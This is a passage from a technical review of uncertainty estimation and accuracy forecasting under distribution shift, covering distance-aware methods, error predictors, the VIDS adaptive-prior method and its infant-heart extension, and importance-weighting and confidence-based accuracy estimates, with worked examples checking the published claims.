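A Gaussian process is the standard statistical model that accounts for distance from the training data. Its uncertainty is low near the training points and returns to a preset level far from them. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) and DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) apply a Gaussian process to a neural network's features. Both also limit how much each layer can stretch or shrink distances, so that different inputs should still have different features. Density uncertainty layers apply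 a related rule within the network, giving each layer's output more variance when its input is rare under the training distribution.

These methods mainly estimate how unfamiliar an input is. Unlike softmax confidence, their estimates are designed to respond to inputs outside the training support by rising, but the rise depends on which distances the features preserve. Training a classifier favors features that discard whatever the labels do not require. If the features record only whether a case is common or rare, a hospital with mostly severe cases looks exactly like the training population. This kind of failure was measured in the network that could not separate dogs from cats because its training had never required it. Limiting how much the layers shrink distances makes such a collapse less likely, but it does not identify which distances matter for errors.

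The opposite mistake is to raise the uncertainty for a harmless change, such as the earlier move from morning to evening cases. Slavutsky and Blei avoided both mistakes in a small synthetic test by using a prior that adapts to the test inputs.

In an early attempt to combine the two kinds of model, Ovadia and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the last layer of their CIFAR-10 network. Under corruption, it did no better than the Bayesian approximations they had applied to the same layer, which had done worse than plain softmax confidence.

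### Predicting the error directly

Another approach is to learn r. A developer runs the model on held-out labelled data, records where it was wrong, and trains a second model to predict those errors. DEUP (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction) does this and then subtracts an estimate of the aleatoric part. A developer who wants to forecast accuracy should skip the subtraction, because r includes both epistemic and aleatoric errors.

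Outside the support of the training data, an error predictor's output rises only if some feature it uses, such as the estimated density of the input, was already linked to errors in training. DEUP supplies features of this kind, but its forecasts still depend on that link holding beyond the training data.

Gollakota and colleagues ask when a second model can improve on what the first model's own probabilities already imply. Suppose the model gives probability v to a yes-or-no answer y, where y is 1 or 0, and the loss is (y − v)². If v is right, the expected loss is v(1 − v), which they call the self-entropy estimate. The actual loss differs from it by

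(y − v)² − v(1 − v) = (y − v)(1 − 2v)

A second model can predict this difference only if y − v is predictable, which means that the probabilities are systematically wrong on some identifiable group of inputs, a failure of multicalibration. The main theorem bounds the multicalibration error above and below in terms of the second model's advantage, which is the reduction in squared error when it replaces the self-entropy estimate. The multicalibration error over a class of weights is at least half of the largest advantage in a matching class of second models, and at most the square root of the largest advantage in a slightly larger class.

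At v = 1/2 the right side of the identity is always zero. A model that always answers 50% has a squared loss of 1/4 on every input, however badly calibrated it is.

They tested the theory on two datasets, one on credit defaults and one on bank marketing, with six types of model and four types of error predictor. The more miscalibrated a model was on its worst subgroup, the more the error predictor helped. It gave almost no advantage for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were already well calibrated, even within subgroups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the same link to models that decline doubtful inputs, and concludes that how well these models rank their errors depends closely on how well they can forecast them.

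However, an error forecast that is only slightly worse than the correct one in training can still be unsafe under shift. In the running example, replacing the constant 7.5% forecast with the correct 5% and 30% cuts the squared error of the forecast from 0.0694 to 0.0638 on the training population, an 8% improvement that a developer could easily dismiss. On the test population, the constant forecast predicts only half as many errors as occur. This fault has little effect on the training average because only a tenth of the training inputs are rare. An error predictor should therefore be judged on reweighted versions of the held-out data as well as on the original.

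The second model can also use information that was not available to the first. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys an X-ray model trained elsewhere and adds its own doctors' notes. If the hospital has some labelled cases, an error predictor could then find weak spots that no analysis of the X-rays would reveal.

*Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022) tested error predictors under shift on ten tabular datasets. Forecasts based on measures of the shift's size did not generalise to new kinds of data, while error predictors consistently improved the forecasts. All the forecasting models were trained on artificially perturbed data, so the result depends partly on how well those perturbations matched the test data.

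### Tests under graded shift in 2026

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. The models predict a number, such as the strength of concrete, and give an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. An interval that misses the true value counts as an error, so the forecast error rate r̂ is always 5%. The forecast stays right only if the intervals widen by the correct amount wherever prediction gets harder.

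Each method was tested on new data from the training population, on mildly shifted data that overlapped with that population, and on severely shifted data. On five datasets, the severely shifted data lay entirely outside the training range, for example concrete older than any in the training data. On the other two, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. For seven of the methods, the table gives the average share of true values that fell inside the intervals.

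| Method | Training population | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Variational Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
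| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |

Split conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from the errors on held-out training data, which guarantees 95% coverage on the training population, but the guarantee did not hold under the shift. Under severe shift, the methods that always gave an interval were on average overconfident by a wide margin, and a statistical test found no consistent ranking of methods by interval quality. The test used only seven datasets, so it could have missed real differences. The one method that reweighted its calibration data using unlabelled test inputs gave no interval in most cases.

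Most of the losses came from data outside the training range. Average coverage was 46% on the five datasets where that happened and 81% on the two where the relation changed. In one dataset, the models predicted how much heating a building needs, and they were trained on buildings whose window area was at most 25% of the floor-area measure used. For buildings at 40%, tree-based models still predicted the value they had learned for 25%, about 22.8 kWh per square metre, while the true average was 25.4. Their intervals did not move either, so coverage was only 2% to 4%.

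Gaussian processes did widen their intervals, but how much depended on the kernel, the function that sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. On data from a ship's turbine, one kernel's intervals contained every true value, but they were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes, too wide to be useful. A kernel chosen on the training data gave 80% coverage on the turbine data but raised coverage on the heating data from 8% to 48%. Data from the old population cannot show which kernel suits the new region.

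Even without a shift, calibration can fail if the held-out data is too similar to the training data. Using a dataset that follows jet engines over many flights, Lawal and colleagues calibrated on random rows, so the same engines supplied both training and calibration data. Split conformal intervals then covered 90% of values on unseen engines, compared with 96% when they held out whole engines for calibration. A hospital that calibrates a model on further visits by the same patients may make the same mistake.

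Smaller tests on classification also suggest that no method is best everywhere. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compares deep ensembles and dropout with BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights to save computing. On a shifted version of the Adult census data, deep ensembles had the highest epistemic uncertainty, but BatchEnsemble was best on every measure of uncertainty quality, so higher uncertainty under shift does not by itself indicate a better estimate. On shifted breast cancer data, all the methods tied on ECE.

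### Ranking errors and getting the level right

An estimate can order inputs correctly by risk and still give the wrong error rate for a population. Suppose a model in the running example forecasts 7% error on common inputs and 12% on rare ones. The ranking is as good as it can be, and the average forecast on the training population is correct at 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 12% = 7.5%. On the test population, the average forecast is 0.6 × 7% + 0.4 × 12% = 9%, but the true error is 15%. This estimate would help a clinician who wants to check the riskiest cases first, but it would mislead a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

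Lawal and colleagues measured both properties separately. Under severe shift, the deep ensemble's intervals were wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets, but they covered only 60% of the true values. Split conformal prediction's intervals covered 96% of the true values on the training population, but they all have the same width, so they don't indicate which predictions are riskier.

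Some evaluations test whether an uncertainty estimate rises and falls with a model's error, but not whether its level is right. In *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, Mougan and Nielsen (2022) train many copies of a model on random resamples of its data and use the spread of their predictions to track its error. They test this by sorting a dataset by one feature, training on the middle third, and evaluating on all of it. They report that the spread tracks error better than tests for distribution shift do. But they standardise both the uncertainty and the true error before comparing them, which removes any difference in level between the two. The result therefore supports using the spread to detect when a model is getting worse, but not to estimate how large its error has become.

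If the forecasts rank inputs well, a wrong overall level is easy to correct inside the training support. A developer can replace each forecast with the error rate observed at that score on held-out data. This changes the forecasts of 7% and 12% to 5% and 30%, which gives the correct 15% on the test population. The correction works as long as each score represents the same mix of inputs in both populations. That condition fails if severe cases become more common among the rare ones.

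Beyond the support of the training data, there are no observed errors to match the scores to. Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling the deep ensemble's intervals with errors from the new population could restore their coverage, but they did not test whether errors from the old population would also work. Their tuning results give reason to doubt that they would. Settings that improved the intervals on held-out training data also tended to improve them under mild shift, with a rank correlation of 0.40 between the two gains, but the correlation was only 0.04 under severe shift.

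## Training a model to expect shift by resampling its own data

In tests by Lawal and colleagues, settings tuned on the training population helped little under severe shift. A developer could instead tune a model on artificial shifts by drawing small samples of the training data whose mix of inputs happens to differ from that of the whole. Slavutsky and Blei do this in VIDS (Variational Inference under Distribution Shifts), which also makes the model's prior depend on the input it is about to classify. In their synthetic test, VIDS was less certain in the middle of the input range, which the training data did not cover, than at the well-covered edges.

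### A prior that depends on the new input

VIDS replaces the fixed prior p(θ) over a Bayesian network's weights θ with p(θ | x₁, …, x_N, x\*), where x₁ to x_N are the training inputs and x\* is the new one. The prior density is proportional to exp(E). For a classifier, the energy E is

E(θ) = Σ_i Σ_y log p(y|x_i, θ) + Σ_y log p(y|x\*, θ)

The sums over y include every possible answer, right or wrong, so the prior uses no labels.

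With two classes, each input contributes log p + log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of "yes". This is −1.39 at p = 0.5 and −4.62 at p = 0.99. Exponentiating these values shows that, for a single input, the prior makes weights that give p = 0.5 about 25 times as probable as weights that give p = 0.99. The prior therefore favours weights that keep p near 0.5, at the training inputs as well as the new one. It has the same effect as adding every input to the data twice, once labelled "yes" and once "no".

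The new input supplies only one of the N + 1 terms, so its influence depends on how strongly the rest of the evidence determines the answer at x\*. Suppose that without this term the model is 95% confident of "yes", with evidence equivalent to 20 observations (a Beta distribution with parameters 19 and 1). The imaginary "yes" and "no" reduce the confidence to 20/22, or 91%. With evidence equivalent to 1,000 observations, the confidence would fall only to 94.9%, and with evidence equivalent to two, it would fall to 72.5%. Distance from the training data matters only if it weakens the evidence, so a model that is wrongly confident about a distant input remains confident.

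The new term also makes plausible settings of the weights agree more. If p at x\* was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 without the term, adding it lowers the standard deviation of p across weight settings from 0.29 to 0.22 and leaves the average at 50%. Uncertainty measured by this spread therefore goes down. Slavutsky and Blei show the same narrowing in a logistic model with two features, one of which never varies in training. The training inputs cannot separate that feature's coefficient from the intercept, so many combinations of the two are equally plausible. When the feature varies in new inputs, the prior concentrates on particular combinations.

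For numerical outcomes, VIDS averages over a range of possible values and assumes a fixed variance of 1 around each prediction. The energy is then highest when the prediction lies in the middle of the range. The new input's term therefore pulls the prediction towards the middle but does not itself widen the interval around it.

A further theoretical objection is that an unlabelled input gives no evidence about which weights describe it correctly, because p(y|x) is fixed under covariate shift. The x\* term therefore makes more sense as deliberate caution than as something the model has learned from the new input.

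### Whether ordinary Bayesian models stay too certain

Slavutsky and Blei motivate the adaptive prior by arguing that, in the classical model, a new input does not change the posterior over the weights and so does not affect the predictive uncertainty. In *VIDS-Seg*, an extension to medical images, Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026) argue that for the same reason a standard Bayesian network cannot raise its uncertainty far from the training data.

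The posterior over the weights is indeed fixed, but the uncertainty of a prediction also depends on the input that those weights multiply. The textbook chapter *Regression* derives this for Bayesian linear regression. If the coefficients have posterior covariance A⁻¹, the variance of the predicted value at x\* is

x\*ᵀ A⁻¹ x\*

which grows with the size of x\*. Suppose that a line's intercept and slope each have a prior variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 1, and the 100 training inputs have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. The variance at x is then (1 + x²)/101. The standard deviation is 0.10 at x = 0, 0.14 at x = 1 and 1.0 at x = 10, all from one unchanged posterior.

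The same happens in a linear version of the two-feature example. Suppose the second feature always equals ½ in training, and both its coefficient and the intercept have a prior variance of 1. With plentiful data, the posterior variance of the prediction is close to zero when the feature is ½ and 0.8δ² when it is ½ + δ. The ordinary model therefore becomes less certain as the feature moves away from its training value, as Slavutsky and Blei want.

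Classifiers are a harder case. Far from its training data, a network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) is a linear function, so its logits keep growing and its softmax confidence approaches 100%. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a Gaussian distribution over the weights, even over the last layer alone, keeps the confidence from approaching 100%.

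The limit can still be too high, as Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, explain. For two classes, the confidence is approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where m is the mean logit and v its variance. Far from the data, m and √v both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio levels off. If the mean grows by 2 per unit of distance and the standard deviation by 1, the confidence settles at 96%. If the standard deviation grows by 4, it settles at 69%. Kristiadi and colleagues add a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, which brings the confidence down to 50%, or to an even split when there are more classes. They can add it to an already trained network without changing its mean output.

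An ordinary Bayesian model can become less certain far from its data, but its prior and features determine how quickly this happens, whether or not errors become more common there. For instance, a model that has already located the decision boundary may become less certain at the extremes, where it makes the fewest errors. Slavutsky and Blei say that VIDS learns from data how a shift affects performance, which would remedy this.

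### A posterior for each new input

Computing a fresh posterior for every new input would be slow, so VIDS trains an inference network to output one directly:

1. A network already trained on the task converts each input into an embedding, a list of features.
2. VIDS averages the embeddings of the training inputs into a single summary.
3. The inference network takes this summary and the new input's embedding, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each weight in the model's prediction layer.
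4. VIDS draws several sets of weights from these distributions and averages their predictions.

Training the inference network means maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a standard objective for approximating a posterior:

ELBO = E_q[log p(training labels | training inputs, θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

Here q is the distribution that the inference network outputs for x\*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards weights that fit the labels, and the second keeps q close to the adaptive prior.

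In their experiments, Slavutsky and Blei give the second term a small weight, such as 0.005 for photographs of faces. At full weight, the imaginary labels would badly distort the predictions. Where 95% of real labels are "yes", the best-fitting probability of "yes" would be (0.95 + 1)/3 = 65%, compared with 94.6% at a weight of 0.005. But if the code adds up the likelihood over examples, as the published formula does, the same weight makes the new input's imaginary "yes" and "no" count for only 0.005 of a real label each. In that case, it also narrows the posterior as if the model had seen every real label 200 times.

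The objective includes the labels of the training sample but not the labels of x\*, the inputs that stand in for new data. The inference network, unlike an error predictor, therefore gets no direct feedback on whether the model was right about x\*. A developer who has an unlabelled test sample can use its inputs as x\* during training. Without such a sample, VIDS has to create substitutes.

### Synthetic environments

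A synthetic environment is a pair of samples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original training data. One sample serves as the training set, and a much smaller one serves as the test set. Slavutsky and Blei call their approach an inverse bootstrap because it relies on the few resamples that differ from the original data, whereas the ordinary bootstrap relies on most resamples resembling it.

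In the running example, rare inputs make up 10% of the training data and 40% of the test population. A sample of 20 training inputs contains two rare ones on average, and about one sample in 2,400 contains eight or more, which matches or exceeds the test share. Samples must be small because the chance that one matches a given shift falls roughly as exp(−m × KL), where m is the sample size and KL is the divergence between the new mix and the old. For this shift KL is 0.31, so the exponential factor is about 1 in 500 for a sample of 20 but 1 in 10²⁷ for a sample of 200.

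Since nobody knows which environment will resemble the real test population, Slavutsky and Blei want the posterior to do well in all of them. They add up the ELBOs of the environments and include a term for their variance:

ELBO₁ + … + ELBO_L + τ × Var(ELBO₁, …, ELBO_L)

The method maximises this total, so the plus sign in the published formula for VIDS would reward uneven performance. Earlier work on generalisation added the penalty to a loss to be minimised, where a plus sign is correct. Fischer and Özkan Elsen write the term with a minus sign, as a total to be maximised requires. The plus sign in the VIDS formula is probably a notation error, and the formula does not show which sign the code used.

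The variance penalty is also small. Two environments with ELBOs of −10 each have the same sum as two with −5 and −15, but their variance is 0 instead of 25. At the published τ of 0.001, this gives the even pair an advantage of only 0.025.

### What the guarantee requires

Slavutsky and Blei prove that resampling can eventually reproduce an unseen shift. They divide the inputs into k bins and measure the gap between a sample and the test population by adding up the absolute differences in their shares of each bin. In Proposition 3.1, they show that for any tolerance ε > 0 and any failure probability α > 0, there is a sample size m and a number of samples L such that, with probability at least 1 − α, at least one sample comes within ε of the test population.

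The proposition requires every kind of input in the test population to appear in the training data, because resampling cannot create new kinds. If a tenth of the test inputs were of a new kind, every sample would differ from the test population by at least 0.2. The appendix allows for a small share of unseen inputs by dropping the bins missing from the training data and counting the mismatch against the tolerance.

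The proof sets m to 2(k − 1)/ε, rounded up, and shows that

L = (m + 1)^k × exp(m × KL) × ln(1/α)

samples are enough, where KL is the divergence from the training mix to the closest mix that a sample of size m can represent. As the tolerance shrinks, this bound grows on the order of (1/ε)^k e^(1/ε) ln(1/α). For the running example, with two kinds of input, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, m is 20 and the bound is about 670,000 samples. The bound is loose, since a direct calculation shows that 8,400 samples are enough to find one with exactly eight rare inputs. But with ten kinds of input and a shift of the same divergence, the bound rises to about 10⁴⁷.

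The proposition is only about the mix of inputs. It doesn't establish that a posterior trained on a matching sample will have the right level of uncertainty, or that one matching environment will have much influence among thousands that don't match.

### The chance of a match on CelebA

The published settings are enough to check whether the guarantee could apply to an actual experiment. In each of three experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, Slavutsky and Blei train a network to predict one attribute and use another to create the shift. For example, the network learns to recognise men from 500 photographs, 90% of which show people with heavy makeup, and is then tested on photographs of which only 10% do.

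The synthetic test samples contain 20 photographs. A sample matches the reversed split if 18 of the 20 come from the rarer group, which has a probability of

190 × 0.1¹⁸ × 0.9² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶

The factor of 190 is the number of ways to choose which two photographs come from the common group. Training uses about 500 samples (10 environments in each of 50 steps), so the chance that even one matches is less than 1 in 10¹³. Loosening the definition of a match hardly helps, because the chance that any one sample has at least 16 photographs from the rarer group is about 3 in 10¹³.

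Of 500 samples, only about one would contain seven or more photographs from the rarer group. The largest share of that group in the inference network's training data is therefore usually about 35%, far short of 90%. The experiments on corrupted photographs use the same 90/10 reversal and samples of the same size, but only about 250 of them.

So Proposition 3.1 cannot explain any gains in these experiments. Training on milder shifts might still help the network, or the gains may come from another part of the method, such as the pull towards undecided predictions or the averaging over prediction layers. Results without the synthetic environments or without the adaptive prior could distinguish between these explanations, but Slavutsky and Blei do not report them.

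### What the experiments measured

The clearest evidence about uncertainty comes from two synthetic tests, each with 500 training and 500 test points. Slavutsky and Blei compare VIDS with three distance-aware methods: SNGP, DUE and density uncertainty layers.

In the regression test, the training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the test inputs run up to 1, and the noise grows with the input. The classification test is the earlier one with no training inputs between 0.3 and 0.7. That gap contains 26% of the test inputs. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) for regression, and the accuracy and average calibration error for classification.

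| Method | RMSE, regression | Accuracy, classification | Calibration error, classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS | 0.068 | 90.0% | 0.011 |
| Density uncertainty layers | 0.081 | 90.0% | 0.018 |
| DUE | 0.110 | 88.0% | 0.034 |
| SNGP | 0.488 | 84.4% | 0.099 |

In the classification test, even the best possible model would be right only about 90.6% of the time, because answers near the boundary are unpredictable. VIDS comes close to that limit and has the lowest calibration error, so its average confidence would have been a good forecast of its accuracy. Density uncertainty layers are just as accurate, and their calibration error is less than one percentage point higher, but they put more of their uncertainty at the edges than in the gap. In the regression test, VIDS is the only method that reproduces how the noise grows beyond the training range.

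On real data, Slavutsky and Blei test VIDS under three kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 and the three attribute shifts on CelebA, and on three regression datasets covering house prices, concrete and wine. VIDS had the highest accuracy in all six classification experiments and the lowest average RMSE on all three regression datasets. In the conference record's abstract, they claim that tests on synthetic and real data demonstrate "substantially improved uncertainty estimates under distribution shift". But for the real datasets they report only accuracy and RMSE, which don't show whether the uncertainty rose with the errors.

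A more accurate model can still be more overconfident. Slavutsky and Blei also chose each method's settings for accuracy or RMSE, and those settings may not give the best uncertainty estimates. Their comparison leaves out deep ensembles, the strongest method on images in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues.

### From adult to infant hearts

VIDS-Seg includes a deep ensemble and measures uncertainty on real data. Fischer and Özkan Elsen train networks to outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images from more than 10,000 adult studies, then test them on images of children without retraining.

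A typical segmentation network has tens of millions of weights, too many for an inference network to output. VIDS-Seg therefore freezes all but the final layer, which converts the features at each pixel into scores for "ventricle" and "background". The inference network outputs a distribution over only that layer's weights. Training uses 40 synthetic environments with samples of 32 images, all of adults.

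Fischer and Özkan Elsen compare VIDS-Seg with an ensemble of ten networks and with PHiSeg, a model designed to capture ambiguity in how experts draw outlines. They measure accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1. All three methods averaged between 0.84 and 0.85 for infants under one year, and above 0.90 for every older group, from toddlers to teenagers. The move from adults to children therefore reduced accuracy much more for infants than for older children.

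To evaluate the uncertainty, Fischer and Özkan Elsen compute the entropy of the prediction at each pixel, which is highest at a probability of 50%. They then correlate the entropy map with the error map, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect linear match. The table gives the average correlation per image for 304 infant images and 5,492 images of older children, before and after temperature scaling on adult data.

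| Method | Older children, raw | Infants, raw | Older children, scaled | Infants, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS-Seg | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| PHiSeg | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

VIDS-Seg is better than the ensemble at showing where in an image its outline is wrong. Temperature scaling reduces its lead on infants from 0.13 to 0.08, so part of the gap came from poorly scaled confidence, but the remaining difference is statistically significant. A clinician correcting an outline could use a map of likely errors to decide where to look.

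Like the test by Mougan and Nielsen, the correlation ignores the overall level of uncertainty, so it does not show whether VIDS-Seg would warn a hospital about infants. Doubling every value in an image's uncertainty map would leave the correlation unchanged. In the table, the ensemble's correlation is slightly higher for infants than for older children, although its outlines for infants are worse.

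Fischer and Özkan Elsen conclude that ensembles remain overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, but this correlation cannot establish that, and they do not report the average uncertainty for each age group. A developer could use their data to test this directly by setting an alarm threshold that 5% of held-out adult images exceed, then measuring the share of images in each age group that exceed it. A useful alarm would sound often for infants and rarely for older children, whose anatomy also differs from adults' but whose outlines remain accurate. If it sounded equally often for all children, it would be detecting unfamiliar patients rather than errors.

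Resampling gives little reason to expect such a selective alarm. Resampling adult data never produces an infant, so the support condition of Proposition 3.1 fails if the bins distinguish infant hearts from adult ones. At test time, the uncertainty comes from an inference network that has processed only adult images, so its output for an infant is an extrapolation. The uncertainty may still rise, but neither the adaptive prior nor the proposition guarantees this.

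Fischer and Özkan Elsen also estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat, to identify infants with a value below 50%. The AUROC was 0.94 for VIDS-Seg, 0.90 for the ensemble and 0.81 for PHiSeg. Fischer and Özkan Elsen suggest that better-placed uncertainty leads to better clinical results. But the AUROC is calculated by ranking infants by their estimated ejection fraction, not by the uncertainty of the estimate, so it measures the quality of the predictions. The infant group also has only about 152 studies, with two images each, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion from the 0.04 difference between VIDS-Seg and the ensemble.

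They propose alerting a clinician whenever the entropy exceeds a threshold, but acknowledge that the signal may need further calibration before it can serve as an alert on its own. Conformal methods could set the threshold from adult data, but their guarantees do not carry over to infants. Setting it directly for infants would require labelled infant images, which could also be used to measure the model's accuracy on infants.

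## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled test inputs

When a model is deployed at a new hospital, inputs from the test population q are available long before their labels. Several methods estimate the model's accuracy on q by combining these unlabelled inputs with labelled validation data from the training population p. The identifiability proposition implies that each method depends on an assumption about the shift, so a user needs to know what that assumption is and what evidence would show that it is false.

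### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the error rate in use is E_p[w r], so a developer can estimate it by multiplying each validation error by the importance weight of its input. The weights are unknown, but a second classifier, trained to tell training inputs from test inputs, can supply them. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, train such a classifier on equal numbers of inputs from each population. By the formula given earlier for where an input came from, the probability g(x) that x is a training input is then 1 / (1 + w(x)), so

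w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x)

The weight is the odds that x came from the test sample. In the running example, g is 20% for rare inputs and 60% for common ones, so the odds are 4 and 2/3, as they should be. The estimate is then

estimated error = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) e_i

where e_i is 1 if the model is wrong on validation case i and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 1,000 validation cases include 900 common ones with 45 errors and 100 rare ones with 30. The estimate is (45 × 2/3 + 30 × 4) / 1,000 = 15%, which is correct.

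Each rare case counts four times, so the estimate rests on less evidence than 1,000 equally weighted cases would provide. The effective sample size, n / E_p[w²], measures this loss. Here E_p[w²] = 0.9 × (2/3)² + 0.1 × 4² = 2, so the effective size is n/2, or 500 cases. This rule of thumb ignores where the errors fall. In the example, the errors are concentrated on the heavily weighted inputs, so the forecast is only about as precise as an estimate from 360 labelled test cases.

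The effective sample size falls sharply when the supports of the training and test distributions barely overlap. Suppose rare inputs still make up 40% of the test population but are scarcer in the training data.

| Share of rare inputs in training | Weight of a rare input | Effective size of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 500 |
| 1% | 40 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 6 |

In the last row, there is a 37% chance that the validation sample contains no rare inputs. Every weight would then be about 0.6, and the effective size calculated from these equal weights would be the full 1,000. Checking the average weight as well as the effective size would show the problem, because the average should be close to 1.

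Small shifts in many variables can reduce the effective sample size as much as one large shift. Suppose 20 independent variables are normally distributed and the mean of each shifts by half a standard deviation. E_p[w²] is then e⁵, or about 148, so 10,000 validation cases have an effective size of about 67. If only one variable had shifted, the effective size would be about 7,800.

Large weights are also hard to estimate. The weight is 49 if g(x) is 2% and 99 if it is 1%, so an error of one percentage point in the classifier's output roughly doubles the weight. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared error of the weights that grows with (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. When they repeated the estimation ten times on the same digit images, the weights of individual images varied greatly between runs.

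Partly to avoid these problems, some researchers weight by a single variable. In the version that Garg and colleagues tested, the weights depend only on the model's confidence. This assumes that the error rate at each confidence level is the same in both populations, a much stronger assumption than a fixed p(y|x). After temperature scaling, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points on Amazon reviews but 31.5 points on unseen subtypes of everyday objects. Most published results for "importance weighting" on images come from this version, so they are not evidence about weights based on the full input.

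### From average confidence to a threshold

Confidence methods do not need to estimate weights. Average confidence (AC), the simplest, takes the mean of the model's highest class probability over the m test inputs:

AC_q = (1/m) Σ max_j f_j(x_i)

It is correct if the model is calibrated on q, or if its overconfidence on some inputs happens to cancel its underconfidence on others. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, propose the difference of confidences (DoC), which starts from the measured validation accuracy and adds the change in average confidence:

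estimated accuracy = accuracy_p + (AC_q − AC_p)

DoC removes any overconfidence that is the same in both populations. Suppose the model in the running example is 5 points too confident on every input, with 100% confidence on common inputs and 75% on rare ones. Its average confidence is 97.5% in training and 90% in use. AC overestimates accuracy by 5 points, while DoC gives 92.5% + 90% − 97.5% = 85%, which is correct. But if confidence is 96% on common inputs and 88% on rare ones, average overconfidence grows with the share of rare inputs, and DoC gives 90.1% instead of 85%.

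Guillory and colleagues tested 12 image networks trained on ImageNet. On natural shifts, such as video frames, sketches and newly collected photographs, accuracy was 23 points lower on average than on the original data. AC's estimates of accuracy were off by 9.2 points and DoC's by 7.2. They reduced DoC's error to 5.0 points by fitting a line between changes in confidence and changes in accuracy on artificially corrupted images. Lines fitted instead to how well a classifier could tell shifted images from original ones did not do significantly better than assuming no change in accuracy, so the size of a shift was again a poor predictor of the accuracy lost.

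All the methods failed on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers get them wrong. Accuracy fell by an average of 87 points, leaving at most 13%. AC's estimates were off by 47.6 points and DoC's, with the fitted line, by 38.9. Almost all of these errors must be overestimates, because the true accuracy was so low. The collectors chose the photographs knowing what an ImageNet classifier had predicted, and confidence is of little use when a shift makes confident errors more common.

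Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, replaces the average with a count. The developer chooses a threshold t so that the share of validation inputs with a score below t equals the validation error rate:

P_p(s(x) < t) = error_p

The score s is either the highest class probability or the negative entropy of all the probabilities. The forecast for the test population is the share of its inputs below the same threshold:

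estimated error_q = P_q(s(x) < t)

In the running example, 7.5% of training cases must fall below the threshold. Those cases can be split between common and rare inputs in many ways, which lead to different forecasts.

| Common inputs below t | Rare inputs below t | Forecast error in use | True error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 0% | 75% | 30% | 15% |
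| 8% | 3% | 6% | 15% |

Only the first model gives the right forecast. The second forecasts no drop in accuracy, the third overestimates the error and the fourth forecasts an improvement. A developer who compares only the overall share below t with the overall error rate cannot tell the four apart. Comparing the share and the error rate within each known group of validation inputs would reveal the problem with the last three.

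ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even if it marks the wrong inputs as errors. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which one feature determines the answer and a second usually agrees with it but is sometimes misleading. The model relies on both features, so it errs only on misleading cases. Suppose these cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on the first feature, and the model gets those below 0.4 wrong. Its confidence is lowest near 0.4, so the threshold marks the cases between 0.2 and 0.6. Half of the marked cases are right answers, and ATC misses the most confident errors, which are below 0.2. The estimate still stays correct however common misleading cases become, because ATC marks 40% of them and the model gets 40% of them wrong.

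The cancellation can fail if the range of the first feature shrinks. If that feature ranges only from 0 to 0.5 in the misleading cases, the model errs on 80% of them but ATC marks only 60%, so it overestimates accuracy. A developer can detect this kind of change from unlabelled inputs by comparing the whole distribution of scores, not just the share below t.

In their tests, ATC was usually the most accurate of these methods. On new versions of ImageNet, estimates of one network's accuracy were off by an average of 6.0 points with AC, 5.8 with DoC and 0.8 with ATC. On unseen subtypes of animals in the Living-17 dataset, the errors were 26.1, 25.7 and 11.4 points. In a related test on Living-17, they fitted DoC to labelled shifts that involved only familiar subtypes. This reduced its error on unseen subtypes from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without this fitting.

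### Recalibrating with weights

Importance weights can also correct a model's confidence. Park and colleagues use temperature scaling, but weight each validation case by its estimated w(x) so the chosen temperature suits the test population. The method requires weights with a known upper limit. To make such a limit more plausible, they also train a layer of features that makes the two populations hard for a classifier to tell apart.

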